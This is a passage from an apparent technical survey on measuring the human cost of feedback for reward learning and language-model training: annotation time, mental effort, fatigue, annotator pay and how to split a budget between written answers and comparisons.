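| Comparison with ties | 7.36 | 163 | 326 |
| Comparison with safety reason | 7.88 | 152 | 305 |

From 20 minutes onwards, all three kinds of comparison produced considerably better driving than labels did for the same feedback time. The results for safety were less clear. Comparisons without reasons kept the car off the grass no better than labels, and DROPJ was noticeably safer only after 40 minutes.

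Comparisons already lead when the graph is plotted by time, and plotting it by number of queries would almost certainly widen that lead. At 20 minutes, about 169 comparisons gave better results than about 723 labels, so each comparison was worth more than four labels on average. With 169 of each, the labeller would have spent 20 minutes on comparisons and less than 5 on labels, and the gap would be larger unless fewer labels somehow worked better than more.

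Counting queries could also favour labels if we defined a query differently. The labeller marked 49 moments in each clip, which took about 81 seconds. If labelling a whole clip counts as one query, the labeller can answer about 15 queries in 20 minutes. A count-matched experiment would then allow only 15 comparisons, which take less than two minutes, and labels could easily outperform them. Measuring in seconds avoids this problem because the time is the same whether we count an hour of labelling as 2,200 queries or 45.

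Each method's time to its own best result is less informative. The best model trained on labels needed 2,205 labels, or about 61 minutes, and the best models trained on comparisons needed 500 queries, or 59 to 66 minutes. These times are similar, but the model trained on labels drove significantly worse than the DROPJ model.

The safety reason added about half a second per query compared with the version that allowed ties, or roughly four minutes over 500 queries. That is little extra time for safer driving, although the more cautious car also covered less track. The interface helps keep the added time short because the labeller only has to press a button and can often skip the question about preference.

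### Savings in simulation and in practice

In the text-labelling studies described earlier, active learning saved less effort when researchers counted seconds instead of words, but it still saved some. Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, tested whether it would also save effort when people did the work live. Two nurses marked medical problems, treatments and lab tests in sentences from clinical notes. Each worked for 120 minutes on randomly selected sentences and, a week later, for 120 minutes on sentences that an algorithm selected. The algorithm preferred sentences that the entity-recognition program was unsure about, but took them from different groups so that the nurses wouldn't label many similar ones in a row.

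In simulation, the algorithm had reached an F-score of 0.713 after about 7,200 words, compared with 0.696 for random selection. That word count was chosen to represent two hours of work at one word per second. The nurses' results were mixed.

| After 120 minutes | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, algorithm | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
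| Words in those sentences | 8,023 | 6,333 | 7,325 | 6,455 |
| F-score | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

How much the algorithm saved over random selection in these two-hour sessions depends on the unit of cost. It reached similar accuracy with nearly two-thirds fewer sentences. It used 21% fewer words for one nurse and 12% fewer for the other. It saved no time on average, because it did slightly worse than random selection for the first nurse and slightly better for the second.

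The algorithm selected sentences that were more than twice as long and contained nearly three times as many medical terms. The simulation accounted for length by counting words, but it assumed that every word takes the same time. In practice, the nurses needed 27% and 13% more time per word for the algorithm's sentences. This agrees fairly well with Tomanek and Hahn's recorded times, in which sentences selected by active learning took about a quarter longer per word.

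The nurses' mistakes also affected accuracy. With random selection, the program trained on the first nurse's labels was less accurate than the one trained in simulation (0.680 against 0.696), even though the nurse labelled about 800 more words. The simulation used the official labels, which the nurses' labels matched with F-scores of only 0.81 to 0.83.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the algorithm should take annotation time into account and planned to fit a formula for it to the times they had recorded. Tomanek and Hahn's replay suggests that this could help, though probably less than it did when exact times were known in advance.

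### Small samples and practice

The ratio of about 4.3 between the times for comparisons and labels comes from one person, the original labeller, so it is weak evidence about people in general. This labeller's times for plain comparisons in the racing game had a standard deviation of 6.47 seconds. Over 500 comparisons, this gives a standard error of only about 0.3 seconds, but that describes the uncertainty about the labeller's own average. The second labeller took 6.39 seconds per comparison, about 10% less, but the paper gives no second person's time for labels.

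The significance tests in the racing study have the same limitation. Each trained model drove on ten randomly generated tracks, and the tests compare those drives. A low p-value is evidence that one trained car drives better than another on such tracks, but not that another person's labels and comparisons would produce the same difference.

The second labeller's answers give some reassurance about DROPJ. Among pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on only about 2% of those with an unsafe clip, but on 23% of the others. The car trained on the second person's answers scored about as well and stayed off the grass completely.

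With ten people, a small difference in time can easily be due to chance. Suppose the percentage of time that participants saved by typing comments had a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure). The average saving would then have a standard error of about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the 11.3% saving that Hirota and colleagues found. The claim that the robot learns more per query from comments has stronger support, because the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

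Practice can produce a false difference between methods if everyone uses them in the same order. Both nurses worked with random selection first, so they were more practiced when they used the algorithm. The second nurse marked about 7% more terms per minute in the later session, and that was the only case in which the algorithm did better. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this effect with training beforehand and a week's gap, but we can't rule it out with two people who followed the same order.

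Hirota and colleagues reduced this problem by having half the participants start with each type, and Wilde and colleagues randomised the order. Varying the order balances the effects of practice across the group, but participants may still discover what they want while using the first type and give clearer answers with the second. Wilde and colleagues addressed this by asking participants to write down their preferences before they began. This probably made the answers more consistent, but it made participants less like ordinary users, who may not know what they want until they have watched several runs.

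A short study also tends to time beginners. A slider or a text box may be slow for the first ten queries and much faster by the hundredth, while choosing between two buttons takes little practice. Giving participants equal practice with each type of feedback doesn't remove this bias if one type takes longer to master. Researchers could check for it by reporting the average time separately for early and late queries.

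### Judgements of one minute and reasons of five

What researchers count as annotation time can matter as much as their choice of participants. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The annotators then watched a replay of their work and explained their reasons aloud. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, while the spoken reasons took 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness.

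He et al. describe reasons as taking about five times as long as judgements, but they measured the two times differently. For judgements, they counted the time from when the item appeared to the final rating, and removed any pause longer than 30 seconds. For reasons, they used the length of the recording. If an annotator sits still for 40 seconds while reading a long reply, that time may be left out of the total, while 40 seconds of silence in a recording still counts.

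The log of clicks and mouse movements can't reliably show whether someone who pauses is thinking or has stepped away. If removing pauses cut an average of 30 seconds of real reading from each judgement, the true time would be about 87 seconds, and reasons would take between three and four times as long as judgements instead of about five. The recordings could also understate how long reasons take if annotators watched part of the replay before speaking.

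Whether it is worth spending five minutes on the reasons for a judgement depends on how many judgements the researchers already have. He and colleagues showed language models a few of an annotator's past judgements and tested how well they predicted that person's next ones. Averaged over all their settings, adding reasons raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. Showing four examples instead of one raised it by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness. Three more judgements take about three minutes, which is less time than giving reasons for one, so collecting more judgements is probably the better use of time at first. But going beyond four examples hardly helped, so at that point adding reasons may be better.

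The time it takes to give a reason also depends heavily on how the question is asked, so no single figure covers every way of asking for reasons. In the racing game, giving a safety reason by pressing a button added half a second, while the spoken reasons took more than 500 times as long. The tasks are very different, though, and a spoken explanation can reveal considerations that no designer thought to put on a button.

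### What to count as human time

A fair total includes all the time from when a query appears until the person submits an answer, including watching, replaying and thinking. It should also include time spent on queries the person skips. In the racing game, both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, often because the learned simulator produced a distorted picture. The paper doesn't make clear whether its 500 queries include skipped ones. If they don't, and a skip takes as long as an answer, the DROPJ total would rise from 66 minutes to at least 92.

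Researchers should treat pauses the same way for every feedback type and report the total with and without them. They should also use the mean rather than the median to estimate a budget, because slow answers add to the total time. Spoken reasons about helpfulness took a median of 210 seconds and a mean of 275. A laboratory that used the median to budget for 1,000 of them would underestimate the work by about 18 hours.

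It is harder to decide how to treat waiting time and work done before the first question. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* leaves both out of its feedback times, which are the average seconds per query multiplied by the number of queries. The person also drove ten episodes of about 30 seconds each to produce the clips, which added about 5 minutes. In an older method, ReQueST, the computer generates the clips instead, which took more than 3 minutes per clip. The table compares the two methods at 2,205 labels each.

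| What counts as human time | Computer generates the clips | Person drives to produce the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Answering and driving | 61 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Answering, driving and waiting | 206 minutes | 66 minutes |

Generating clips by computer takes less human time if only active work counts, and about three times as much if waiting counts too. Including the wait is more realistic when the person has to stay at the screen, because three minutes is too short to do much else. If the person can leave and return to a finished batch, they can use most of the wait for other things. Waiting time should appear on its own line, since a faster computer could remove it without changing the questions.

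Designers can also reduce waiting by letting people continue while the computer works. Chen and colleagues' system showed the nurses the next sentence immediately and updated its program in the background. As a result, the algorithm sometimes selected sentences using an outdated version of the program and may have chosen less useful ones. A system that made the nurses wait for every update might have needed fewer sentences but more of their time.

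Preparation that both feedback types share doesn't change which is quicker, but it can make the difference trivial. In the racing game, labels and comparisons both needed the 5 minutes of driving and 600 recorded episodes, which the researchers had played themselves to build the simulator. At 30 seconds each, those recordings would take 5 hours, far longer than the hour or so of feedback. A company that already has recordings from its vehicles can ignore this time, but a laboratory that has to make them may save more time by making fewer recordings than by switching from labels to comparisons.

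The report should list training time separately, as a fixed amount. The nurses spent almost six hours on instruction and practice, including breaks, before the first two-hour test, so a total based only on the test would badly underestimate the time a small project takes. The total should exclude time spent on tasks that only the experiment required. Hirota and colleagues' participants stopped after every five answers to rate the robot, but someone training a robot at home wouldn't need to do that.

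## Mental effort and tiredness as a cost

Researchers usually measure mental effort with a questionnaire or a second task, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about which type of feedback is the most demanding.

### Rating scales and second tasks

The Paas scale is a single question about how much mental effort a task demanded, with answers from 1 to 9. The NASA Task Load Index has separate questions about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers sometimes use only a few of these questions, because a long questionnaire is itself tiring.

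Mental effort can be measured by adding a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. Attention is limited, so someone absorbed in the main task should react more slowly. Reaction time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the task, but the second task may disrupt the main one.

Neither method gives a unit that we can add up over queries. A rating describes a level of effort, so a person might rate a task 4 after one minute or after an hour, and two tasks rated 4 don't make one task rated 8. The zero point is also arbitrary, so when we divide information by cost, the ranking can depend on the scale. Suppose a demonstration is worth 1.6 comparisons, and people rate demonstrations 6 and comparisons 4. The cost ratio is 1.5, so demonstrations rank first. If the scale ran from 0 to 8 instead of 1 to 9, the same people would presumably answer 5 and 3. The cost ratio would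 then be 1.67, and comparisons would rank first. Converting seconds to minutes can't change the ranking, because zero seconds is also zero minutes.

Reaction times are in milliseconds, so they can be added up, but the total depends on how often the circle changes colour. Doubling the number of changes roughly doubles the total delay without making the main task any harder. Multiplying the average delay by the length of the task would avoid this, but it assumes that ten minutes of heavy load count the same as twenty minutes of half the load. Both methods are better suited to ranking feedback types by how demanding they are for the same group of people.

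### Four types of feedback in two tasks

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used both methods to compare four types of feedback. They recruited 150 people through Prolific and kept data from 144. Half of those 144 worked with a lunar lander and half with image captions. Each person used all four types, in varying order, and answered five questions with each after instructions and practice.

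| Feedback type | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly a landing with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Yes/no answer | Give one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking the good part | Select the best stretch of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the image that best justify the caption |

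The next table gives the order of preference and, for the other results, only the statistically significant differences. A missing difference doesn't prove that two types of feedback are equal.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer time | Longest for marking; longer for comparisons than for demonstrations or yes/no answers | Longest for marking |
| Rated effort | Highest for marking; higher for comparisons than for yes/no answers | Highest for marking |
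| Reaction time on the second task | Slower during demonstrations than during yes/no answers | Fastest during marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and yes/no answers than for the other two | Highest for demonstrations, then yes/no answers |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, yes/no answer, marking | Yes/no answer, comparison, demonstration, marking |

In both tasks, participants also found marking more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than any other type of feedback. The paper's overall test statistics for rated effort must be misprints, since values so close to zero can't be significant. The paper reports the pairwise differences in the table separately.

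Koppol and colleagues expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers, but demonstrations didn't fit this pattern. Choosing one of four controls at each of 50 moments, a pilot could in theory produce 4<sup>50</sup> different flights, whereas a comparison has two possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts instead of considering every possible flight. The number of possible answers limits how much information an answer can carry, but it seems to be a poor guide to how much effort it takes to give one.

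Effort also doesn't fully explain which types of feedback people liked. In the lander task, participants preferred comparisons to yes/no answers, even though comparisons took longer, felt harder and left them less confident. Demonstrations ranked first there but third in the caption task, perhaps because flying a spacecraft is more fun than typing a word. A laboratory that relies on volunteers can't assume that the type of feedback they prefer in one task will also suit them in another.

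### Hard work with fast reactions

Participants rated marking the relevant part of an image as the hardest of the four captioning tasks, but they reacted fastest to the circle in the second task while doing it. Faster reactions on a second task are usually taken to mean that the main task is less demanding, so by this measure marking was the least demanding.

One explanation from Koppol and colleagues is that unknown factors affect how much effort people think they are making. Another is that people spent longer on the harder tasks, which gave them more chances to respond to the circle and may have affected their reaction times. A yes/no answer might take only a few seconds, so the circle would tend to change while the person is still taking in the picture. Someone who spends longer selecting parts of the image also has easier moments, and fast reactions during these would lower their average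 reaction time.

Participants may also react slowly because their fingers are already on other keys when they are typing a caption or steering the lander. This could help explain why, in the lander task, they reacted more slowly when giving demonstrations than when giving yes/no answers. The study wasn't designed to separate this effect from mental effort.

Frustration may distort the ratings, since marking was also the most frustrating type and an annoyed participant might report more effort than the task required. The ratings are probably still more useful for predicting when volunteers will leave, because people leave over how the work feels. Neither measure directly shows how many mistakes people made, and the study used answer times and participants' own confidence as indirect signs of performance.

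### Measured times and assumed costs

The lander results conflict with the hand-set costs in INQUIRE, which Koppol also worked on and which has its own lunar-lander problem. In INQUIRE, a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison and four times as much as a yes/no answer. In Koppol and colleagues' study, a demonstration took less time than a comparison and did not differ significantly in time from a yes/no answer.

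Dividing information by the measured time would select a demonstration even if it carried no more information than a comparison. Rated effort doesn't support giving demonstrations a higher cost either, as participants didn't rate them significantly harder than comparisons. Demonstrations looked more demanding than another type of feedback only on the second-task measure, and only compared with yes/no answers.

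Comparisons took longer, probably because a participant had to watch two flights instead of flying one. Half of the prepared videos showed successes and half showed failures, so some pairs probably had an obvious winner. Close pairs might have taken even longer.

The short demonstration times may be misleading, though. A flight that crashes after a few seconds is a quick but poor demonstration, and the paper doesn't report how many participants landed safely. Researchers who need good landings might have to ask for several attempts. Guiding a real robot arm could also take much longer than pressing four keys, so a higher cost for demonstrations may be reasonable in other settings.

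Koppol and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study measures the burden of giving an answer but not the burden of reaching a given accuracy. This matters most for marking, which did worst on nearly every measure of burden. If one marked stretch taught the learner as much as ten yes/no answers, marking might still take less human time overall. A designer would need a separate experiment to compare how much the learner gains from each type of answer, ideally using answers of similar quality to the answers in this study.

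### Adjusting an option until two are equal

The cost of an indifference adjustment in QUIVER has more evidence. It comes from *How much harder are indifference adjustments?* (2025), an experiment by Wolfgang Haidinger, Burnat and two colleagues. Burnat reports that the 83 roofing professionals who took part needed only about 15% more time and mental effort to adjust an option until it was as good as another than to say which of the two they preferred.

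The increase may be so small because people must understand both options either way, and the adjustment adds only the last step. Roofing professionals may also be used to weighing one feature of a job against another. Someone who has never thought about how much fuel a gentle landing is worth might need far more than 15% extra time.

The time figure is safer to use in a cost formula than the effort figure, because "15% more effort" has a clear meaning only on a scale with a true zero, and questionnaire scales don't usually have one.

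Effort may also make answers less precise, and in QUIVER this has a larger effect than the extra time. Burnat assumes that adjustments contain 20% more noise than comparisons because they are harder to make. In the paper's formula, the information in one adjustment is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of the error, so a 20% increase in σ means the learner needs 44% more adjustments for the same information. Burnat cites no measurement of the noise.

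### How well time stands in for effort

If harder questions always took longer, a laboratory could measure time and ignore effort. There is good evidence that harder questions do take longer within a single type of question. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) analyses more than 66,000 decisions in which people chose between options with several attributes or between payments at different dates. When two options had many differences relative to the gap in their value, people took longer, made more errors and felt less certain. This held after the analysis controlled for how close the options were in value. The result also supports the cost formula of Bıyık and colleagues, which favours pairs of runs that differ mainly in one respect.

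Time and effort also tend to rise together across feedback types. Marking took the longest and received the highest effort ratings in both of Koppol and colleagues' tasks, and the roofing professionals' time and effort rose by about the same percentage. In a group session described in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators took twice as long to compare two sentences as to rate one on a scale. Comparisons also produced the lowest agreement between annotators, while a two-way label produced the highest. Comparing was apparently harder as well as slower, because annotators had to read and process both sentences first.

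Time is less closely linked to which type of question people prefer. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), users of a tool for choosing between jobs answered about 15 comparisons in a minute (4 seconds each), but only 8 to 10 questions that involved ranking or grouping the options (6 to 7.5 seconds each). Users rated ranking as high effort only slightly more often, and more of them preferred it than any other type. They tried each type for only a minute, so they might have felt differently after an hour.

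Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a study of 360 people who guided a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Each round took longer when people ranked several results than when they compared two. Yet in the news task, satisfaction averaged 74 out of 100 with a ranking that allowed ties and 64 with comparisons.

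This is weaker evidence against counting seconds than it seems. Ou and colleagues didn't measure mental effort, and the satisfaction score mostly reflects how much people liked the final summary and whether they thought the program had improved it. The difference was significant only when they tested those two interfaces directly, and a broader analysis of the comparison and list interfaces found no significant difference. People may accept slower questions if they expect a better result, which is a reason to measure the result as well as the burden.

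So time seems a reasonable substitute for effort when comparing feedback types over a few questions. The second-task results from the captioning study suggest otherwise, but they are hard to interpret because the tasks differ so much in length. Time is much less reliable over a long session, because tired people may speed up.

### What tiredness does to an answer

Tiredness can lower the information rate by making answers slower, less accurate or both. The table uses invented times and error rates for a comparison in which the learner assigns equal probability to both answers.

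| Annotator | Time | Wrong answers | Information | Information rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10 s | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.053 bits/s |
| Tired, slower | 12 s | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.044 bits/s |
| Tired, slower and less accurate | 12 s | 15% | 0.39 bits | 0.033 bits/s |
| Tired, hurrying | 8 s | 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.035 bits/s |

Slowing down by a fifth reduces the information rate by 17%. Adding 5 percentage points of error brings the total loss to 39%, so the extra errors reduce the rate more than the extra time does. The learner gets about a third less information per second from the hurrying annotator than from the rested one, even though the hurrying annotator answers 20% faster. Counting only seconds per answer would make hurrying look like an improvement.

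QUIVER's fatigue formula, in which each adjustment raises the cost of the next, describes only the second row. Burnat warns that tired people may also give less precise adjustments and more erratic comparisons, and suggests modelling both effects together. If a feedback type leads people to hurry, the time per response could fall, whereas the formula would have it rise.

People often get faster as they work. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers judging whether statements were true spent considerably more time on the first statements than on the last, and tended to make fewer searches for evidence as they went on. It attributes this to fatigue, boredom or learning. Answer times alone can't show whether a worker has become more efficient by learning to find evidence with one search, or less reliable by no longer looking for it.

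### Agreement over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

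Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The students, particularly two of them, also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which could mean that they had begun to label automatically. The typical time between labels shrank from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Measured by time, the later labels would therefore have seemed to take less than half as much effort.

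Hurrying doesn't seem to have caused the drop in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Abdulmumin and colleagues instead found that agreement was most strongly linked to the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. They suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread the later batches over more days.

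This doesn't rule out tiredness, because the tweets labelled close together came mostly from the early batches, when the students were also fresher. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side, and could have discussed it even though the software hid their labels from each other. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since two tired students who both choose "neutral" without thinking will agree.

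The study covers weeks of work on one type of label, so it can't show how quickly errors rise within a session, or whether comparisons tire people faster than demonstrations. *Minority Reports* (2025) comes closer to measuring the first. It states that annotators' ability to answer correctly varies with how long they have worked without rest, and tracks how often their answers differ from the majority's. However, it charts these rates by calendar hour rather than time since the last break. To get a realistic value for α in QUIVER's formula, a designer would have to time annotators from the start of a session and include questions with known answers at regular intervals.

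### Tiring people before they start

Training can use up some of the attention that people need for answering. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants to judge runs by regret, meaning how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. In one experiment, participants learned about two task settings before the lesson on regret, and the lesson did not influence their choices as the researchers had hoped. The researchers suspect that learning so much at once had tired the participants, and a survey about how hard it was to stay focused somewhat supports this.

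A longer training course may not always produce better answers on the same day. Two hours of flying lessons could improve a volunteer's landings but leave the volunteer too tired to demonstrate many. Holding the lesson and the demonstrations on separate days might help, though the volunteer would have to come back.

### Paying for rest

A laboratory can turn part of the cost of tiredness into hours by scheduling breaks. In *BanglaMemeX* (2026), annotators labelled 3,000 Bangla internet memes for features such as sarcasm and offensiveness. They worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, each followed by a compulsory break of 10 to 15 minutes. They also had a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes per daily session, because annotators in an earlier trial had reported paying less attention and struggling with subtle distinctions beyond that number.

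Breaks of this length add 20% to 33% to the time spent labelling. In the invented example, including them would lower a rested annotator's rate from 0.053 bits per second to between 0.040 and 0.044. That is still higher than the 0.033 of an annotator who works without breaks and becomes slower and less accurate, so the breaks would be worthwhile if they fully prevented the decline. The limits in *BanglaMemeX* are based on what annotators said about their own attention, and a laboratory experiment could test them by comparing error rates just before and after a break.

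Reordering the questions is an easier remedy. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) warns that giving the same label repeatedly makes fatigue, distraction and frustration more likely, and recommends shuffling the items so that similar ones don't follow one another. This is simple with a fixed collection of memes or tweets. But a reward learner that selects each query by its expected information may select several similar landings in a row, and varying them would sometimes mean choosing a slightly less informative query.

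## Pay and annotator training in language-model data collection

A laboratory that pays its annotators can measure the total cost of their feedback, breaks and training in money. This matters most for language models, because companies buy large numbers of human judgements for them. In this setting, a demonstration is usually a written answer for the model to imitate, and a comparison is a choice between two of the model's answers. Annotators can also mark the errors in a single answer.

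### From a wage to the price of a usable label

Suppose an answer takes *t* hours and the annotator earns *w* dollars an hour. The price of one usable label is then roughly

$$p = \frac{w\,t\,m\,(1+q)(1+f)}{u} + \frac{F}{N}.$$

Here *m* is the number of people who answer each query, *q* is the number of check questions per real question, *f* is the platform's fee as a share of pay, and *u* is the share of answers the laboratory can use. *F* is the fixed cost, spread over *N* usable labels. The terms before the plus sign give the marginal cost.

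Published projects suggest realistic values. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid $1.65 for about six minutes' work on one question, or $16.50 an hour. They later dropped about one comparison in eight because the annotator had marked it as a tie. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a survey with 3 screening questions for every 15 real ones; one asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study that bought hate-speech labels rather than reward feedback, the recruitment platform's fee was a third of the annotators' pay. The table applies these figures to a six-minute answer and assumes two people answer each question.

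| Added cost | Price so far |
|---|---|
| Six minutes at $16.50 an hour | $1.65 |
| A second person answers each question | $3.30 |
| 3 check questions for every 15 real ones | $3.96 |
| Platform fee of one third | $5.28 |
| One answer in eight is unusable | $6.03 |

No single project paid all of these costs, but together they bring the price of a label to 3.7 times the original pay. Repeated labelling adds the most. A laboratory that only wants to measure agreement can repeat the labelling for a sample, as Wu and colleagues did with 300 questions.

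A platform fee raises the price of written answers and comparisons by the same percentage, so it doesn't change which costs more. Repeated labelling might change that, because a laboratory may want three votes on a close comparison but would seldom pay three people to answer the same prompt.

### Recruitment, screening and training

The hate-speech study gives an unusually complete account of its costs, which were £18 for a 20-minute test, £54 for an hour-long pilot, £162 for three hours of main work and £77.92 in platform fees. The total was $416 for 5,000 labels, or 8.3 cents each. Pay for the main work was only 52% of the total.

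The study uses the same 8.3 cents to price smaller jobs, so 530 labels cost $44. That rate is fair for 530 labels taken from a larger order, but a laboratory that wanted only 530 would still have to run the test and the pilot. If those phases and their share of the fee stayed the same, and the main work shrank in proportion to the number of labels, the bill would be about $159, or 30 cents per label.

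Selecting annotators can be just as expensive for a small project. Wu and colleagues gave applicants five practice questions, read about 70 submissions and chose 15 people. At the normal working speed and pay, the applicants' time would have cost about $578. That adds 17 cents per question over the 3,353 questions on which the chosen workers marked errors. Over 100 questions, it would add $5.78 per question, more than three times the pay for the work itself. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent reading submissions and sending workers comments throughout the project.

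The best-known example of careful annotator screening is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and document their training data, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It tested whether applicants noticed sensitive content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Such screening can raise agreement without training, by selecting people who already judge as the researchers do. OpenAI also revised its guidelines during the project. Annotators presumably had to learn the changes, so some of their training took place after the project began.

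The first InstructGPT model had another starting cost. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that contractors had to write requests as well as respond to them, because OpenAI did not yet have a model that people would send instructions to. After it released one, users supplied most of the requests. A later project could therefore pay less per label even if its annotators worked no faster.

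Companies have since become more secretive. *Decoding Alignment* finds no comparable information about annotators for GPT-4 or later work, so researchers who compare feedback types by price usually have to estimate the prices.

### Written answers and comparisons on one budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a budget between written answers and comparisons. They first trained a model to imitate the written answers, then adjusted it with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The four tasks were summarising, giving helpful replies, following instructions and solving school mathematics. They tried budgets of up to 20,000 examples, with written answers making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

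Written answers alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, using more comparisons worked better, but leaving out written answers hurt results, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave a bare answer with no working, and it did not learn the step-by-step format from comparisons alone. Using less than 10% of the budget for written answers largely solved this problem.

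These experiments count a written answer and a comparison as one example each, so they treat the two as equally expensive. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 written answers and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 (15,000 written answers and 5,000 comparisons). The table gives the cost of each set at other relative prices, in multiples of the price of one comparison.

| Price of a written answer | Smaller set | Larger set | Larger set costs |
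|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of a comparison | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 times as much |
| Same as a comparison | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 times as much |
| Twice a comparison | 6,250 | 35,000 | 5.6 times as much |
| Ten times a comparison | 16,250 | 155,000 | 9.5 times as much |

The smaller set costs less whatever the price of each type, because it contains fewer written answers and fewer comparisons. The same would be true if cost were measured in seconds or any other unit that can be added up. Few results in this field depend so little on the choice of unit. However, this result compares two mixtures, so it can't show whether a dollar is better spent on one more written answer or one more comparison.

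The price ratio matters when splitting a budget between written answers and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues redrew some of their curves for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. They recommend buying some written answers and then spending most of a large budget on comparisons, unless written answers are much cheaper. They estimate that a human-written answer costs 50 cents to $1 and a human comparison costs 67 cents. They describe this as a ratio between 1:1 and 2:1, but the figures give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1.

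Those prices also don't match how the researchers obtained some of their data. For the helpfulness task, they used the highest-rated response in an existing collection as the "written" answer. A new answer written by an expert might cost much more and teach the model something different.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used longer answers, one model learned from written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Another learned from 1,000 written answers and from errors that workers had marked in the model's own answers to the other 2,853. Wu and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for writing an answer and 6 for marking one. At those speeds and $16.50 an hour, the first model's data would cost about $15,900 and the second's about $8,800. The second model's answers were more factual. They were also more complete than the first model's in 22% of cases and less complete in 17%, with the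 rest tied.

This supports buying some written answers and then switching to cheaper feedback, but the saving may be smaller than it looks. The workers who marked errors could see a human-written answer to the same question. Wu and colleagues included it so that everyone would interpret the questions in the same way, and they expect marking to work without it. If it doesn't, a laboratory would have to pay for all the written answers as well as the marking.

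### Marking errors and comparing answers

The same study compares two feedback types at equal pay. For error marking, a worker read one answer, marked irrelevant or false passages, noted missing information and wrote a corrected version. For comparisons, a worker read four answers and judged all six possible pairs. Both jobs took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question.

A marked answer cost $1.65, six times the 27.5 cents for a comparison (about 31 cents once ties are excluded). But the researchers turned the marks and corrections into about 27,000 labels for pairs of answers, individual sentences and parts of sentences. These labels cost 17 cents each, so marking was cheaper than comparing per label used in training.

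In a final test on 200 questions, annotators preferred the model trained on marked errors in 61 cases (30.5%) and the one trained on comparisons in 49 (24.5%). The other 45% were ties. Chance could easily produce this gap. The model trained on marked errors did better on counts of specific errors, but these were the kinds of errors it had been trained to avoid. At equal cost, marking therefore seems at least as good as comparing, and better at removing errors the designer can name in advance.

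CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, combined the two types of feedback. Their annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Highlighting good and bad passages, ticking reasons for each and then choosing took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Annotators have to read everything closely either way, so the highlighting added little time. In PERSONAJUDGE, by contrast, giving spoken reasons took several times as long as making the judgements.

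At Wu and colleagues' wage, a plain comparison would cost $1.92 and one with highlights $2.09. A budget of $1,000 would buy about 520 plain comparisons or 480 with highlights, so the highlights would have to make up for about 40 fewer comparisons.

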